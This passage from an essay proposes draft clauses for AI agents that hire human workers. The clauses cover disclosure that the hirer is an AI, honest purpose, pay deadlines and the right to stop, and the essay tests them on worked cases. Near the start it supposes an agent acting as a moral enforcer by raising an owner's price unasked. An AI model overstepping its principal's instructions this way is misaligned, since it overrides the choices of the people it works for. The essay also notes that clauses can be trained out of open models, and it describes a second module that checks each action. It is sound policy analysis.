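The Model Spec's rules on delegation have a similar gap. An agent that passes work on must make sure that third parties keep to the scope it agreed with the user and obey any request to stop work, but there is no rule on whether workers can stop by their own choice.

OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as acting as an enforcer of morality. An agent that read Leo XIII and raised the owner's price to $160 would be doing something nobody asked for. If the specification contained a rule about pay, the agent would only be following instructions. Anyone who wants agents to respect constraints on hiring therefore has to get them into the specification.

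Andon Labs' call for a constitution for AI employers rests on a similar point. The company claims that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude overlooks this role, and it describes a future with AI employers as inevitable. Andon Labs is known for its AI-run businesses, so it has an interest in that prediction, but its call doesn't depend on the prediction because agents are already hiring people. The company didn't specify what such a constitution should contain, apart from the two disclosures that Bengt had missed.

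### Draft clauses

The clauses below give one possible answer. Four are fixed floors, which neither the principal nor the worker can waive:

1. Before a worker accepts, the agent must state in writing that it is an AI, who owes the pay, and how anyone will monitor the work.
2. The agent must state the purpose of the job truthfully, including any plan to train a machine on the result. If it keeps a detail confidential, it must tell the worker that it is doing so.
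3. The agent must state the pay in advance and release it by the morning after the worker finishes, unless it has rejected the work in writing on a ground that it stated beforehand. It must not hold back earned pay to get anything extra.
4. The agent must let the worker stop at any time and pay for the part already done.

Three are defaults. A principal may change them, but the agent must tell the worker about the change before the worker accepts:

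5. The agent offers the customary local price. If the principal sets a lower price, the posting must show both figures.
6. Before a refusal to pay becomes final, or before anyone loses a continuing job, a person who can see the records and reverse the decision must hear the worker's objection. A principal may drop this only for one-off jobs, and only by also offering the same job with a review, at a stated price.
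7. The agent offers the job whole. If the principal wants it split, the agent must also post the whole job for the same total pay.

The last clause covers options:

8. On request, the agent gives step-by-step instructions, tells the worker how the owner is using the result, passes the worker's name to the owner, or applies a wage rate from a board that the owner trusts.

In the Model Spec's terms, the fixed floors would belong at the root or system level and the defaults at the user level. The specification would also need to prevent a principal from changing a default without the worker knowing.

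Clause 4 is a floor even though Catholic and Islamic teaching often require workers to finish. It limits only how the agent may treat someone who leaves, so a Catholic worker can still feel bound to put up the last shelf. The owner may choose how to value unfinished work, as long as the posting explains the method. For example, the owner could use Rabbi Dosa's formula and deduct the extra cost of finding a replacement.

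Leo XIII would object, correctly, that clause 5 allows the bargain he condemned. A fixed floor would satisfy him better, but it would keep the job from people who would rather have it.

### Testing the clauses

In the shelving case, the owner asks only for shelves by Friday at a low price. The agent can offer the worker $120 without the camera or $130 with the camera disclosed. The second offer leaves the owner $5 better off and the worker no worse off, so the agent should probably make that offer, or both. The agent must not use a secret camera, even if the owner asks for it.

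If the owner insists on $50, the posting reads "$50. Customary price: $120." The worker may still take the job because they need the money, so the clause doesn't guarantee a fair price. But the worker knows the offer is low and what price to ask for, and the owner has to make the offer openly. The clause also gives owners no reason to lie to their own agents, unlike a rule that requires them to state the highest price they would pay. To keep low offers from pulling down the customary price, the agent should leave postings with this label out when calculating it.

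If the worker leaves halfway through a $120 job and a replacement charges $90 for the rest, the owner pays $150 in all. The extra $30 is annoying, but the total is still less than the shelves are worth. If the posting included Rabbi Dosa's formula, the owner would pay only $120.

Now suppose a wheelchair user needs shelves lowered at home and has only $70. A fixed floor at $120 would leave them with shelves they can't reach. Under clause 5, the agent posts "$70. Customary price: $120," and a carpenter can take the job because $70 is worth an hour's work to them, or partly as a favor. The agent might attract more carpenters by explaining the disability, but the disability is private information, so the agent should ask its principal first.

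In an essay on justice for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems in socially important roles must give particular attention to how they affect the worst-off. That requirement doesn't decide this case, because the carpenter may be badly off too. A public grant for home adaptations would help both of them, but the agent can't supply one.

Clause 4 needs an exception for jobs like helping the same principal out of the bath, where the helper can't be free to leave halfway. In such jobs, the worker may stop as soon as nobody would be left in danger. The posting should explain this, since a helper who must stay until someone else arrives is agreeing to more than a carpenter is. Clause 6 may also be hard on this principal, who can't pay a reviewer and may not be able to inspect the shelves. It would be fairer for the marketplace to supply reviewers and spread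 the cost over all its jobs.

Other workers want as little to do with the hirer as possible. For example, someone with ten free minutes might want to count the empty spaces in a car park for $3 without giving a name or talking to anybody. Clause 7 doesn't require them to take a bigger job, and nobody learns their name unless they ask for credit. They can also choose the version without a review. The only imposition is a few lines of text about the AI, the payment and the purpose.

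They might prefer to skip those lines, but the one about purpose matters more here than in the shelving case. A burglar who wanted to know when a car park is empty would post this kind of task, and anonymous workers have no conversation that might make them suspicious. The burglar's agent could lie about the purpose, but the clause at least makes the lie a breach that someone can prove later.

### Is obeying the law enough?

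Requiring an agent only to obey the law would avoid many of these arguments. Voters can replace legislators but not the people who write a specification, and courts can enforce laws. OpenAI already tells its models to comply with applicable laws.

But many laws on automated management bind platforms and employers, so they don't cover a shop owner who hires one person for an evening. Even where a law applies, it usually permits a range of terms, and the agent has to choose among them. If the specification doesn't guide that choice, the result depends on the word "cheaply" in the owner's instructions and on whatever the model learned in training, which isn't neutral between the owner and the worker.

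The dignity clauses rarely conflict with the law, because they mostly require more than it does. A country that allows secret filming doesn't require it, so an agent there can obey both the law and a clause that forbids such filming. Where a legislature has set a more protective rule, such as a minimum wage, the agent should follow that rule.

### Are the agreed rules too weak?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes a trade-off between how widely people accept a right and how much guidance it gives. People widely accept negative rights, such as the right not to be harmed, but these rights give little guidance on what to aim for. Positive rights, such as rights to vital goods, give more guidance but have less support. The draft clauses follow this pattern by being strict about deception, which nearly everyone condemns, and lenient about price, on which people disagree.

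Anyone who thinks $50 is exploitation will find this disappointing, and they have a point. Still, weak rules would change a good deal on a marketplace like RentAHuman, where even programmatic postings have been labeled "human". Rules can also be stronger in places where people agree on more. Gabriel discusses aligning AI with the principles of justice that a particular society endorses, and a town with a respected wage board could make the board's rates the local default. He cautions that local support can't justify every practice, which is a reason to keep the fixed floors the same everywhere.

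### Will the work go to less scrupulous agents?

An owner who wants to film secretly could switch to an agent without these rules. At customary prices, disclosing the camera costs the owner $10 per job, so switching would hardly be worth the trouble for a single job. A company that fills 10,000 such jobs would save $100,000, which might well pay for different software.

A developer can't prevent this through its own specification. According to its release notes, OpenAI released two models in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customize them on their own computers, and such a team could train the clauses out. The marketplace is better placed because every agent that uses it has to fill in the same form. It could refuse any posting that leaves the fields for monitoring, purpose and payment date blank, whatever model wrote it. It couldn't tell whether the answers are true, but a false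 answer in a required field is easier to prove than an omission.

The objection is a good reason to limit the burden of the fixed minimum protections. It is a weak argument for having none, since the same reasoning would justify an honest builder in cheating as soon as a competitor does.

### Can an agent check the facts and remember the rules?

OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows a person's full situation. Rules that depend on such knowledge are a poor fit for agents. An agent can't tell whether a worker accepted $50 out of need, or whether $80 would meet the worker's living costs. Most of the fixed floors avoid this problem because they depend on facts the agent already has, such as whether it is an AI and when it released the money. The purpose of the work is harder to state accurately, since the owner may have lied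 to the agent, so the agent should pass on what the owner told it and attribute it to the owner. To support its claim about the customary price, the agent can name the local jobs it compared.

Forgetting is a more serious worry. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and OpenAI drops some older messages from long ChatGPT conversations, possibly without the user noticing. An agent that agrees on Monday to pay by Saturday morning shouldn't have to rely on memory. For the user's side, the Model Spec suggests a written record of what the agent may do, with fields such as the latest time and the maximum cost, which the platform can check and enforce. The same record could hold the payment deadline, the monitoring that the agent disclosed, and the name of the reviewer. The harness could then release the money on Saturday even if the agent had forgotten the agreement.

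Levine and colleagues describe a further safeguard, in which a second AI module checks each action before the agent takes it. Comparing a message with a short list of clauses takes far less computing than working out what everyone would agree to.

Models also break rules that they haven't forgotten. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and may teach the wrong lesson. It has published test scenarios for finding such failures. A developer that adopted these clauses could write similar scenarios for them, including one in which the owner asks the agent not to mention the camera.

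### Should a few companies decide?

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV worries that a few companies would end up setting everyone's morals. OpenAI partly shares this worry, and says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level."

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make the academic version of this objection. According to MINT's summary of their article, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, they examine three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting many people's opinions, training on human feedback, and writing a constitution. They argue that none of these makes a model's output politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree. If they are right, calling the draft clauses "pluralist" doesn't give a company the authority to impose them.

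A company can't avoid the problem by leaving the clauses out, though, because its agents will still offer some price and either mention the camera or not, thousands of times a day. The company can reduce the problem by prescribing as little as possible. Clauses 1 and 2 give workers information they can use according to their own values, whereas a fixed price would replace those values with the company's. Clause 4 imposes more, and a developer that adopts it should admit that it is siding with Jewish law and the republicans against Leo XIII.

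The company can also let other people write the rules. Levine and colleagues suggest taking rules from democratic processes such as citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue. OpenAI's process is narrower. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, staff from several departments approve them, and the public can send feedback. The carpenter who meets an agent through a marketplace may never have used ChatGPT and is unlikely to comment on its specification. A developer could choose a few dozen such workers by lot, along with people who hire them, and pay them to review the clauses. They might well decide that the agent should never offer less than the customary price, or that clause 7 is unnecessary.
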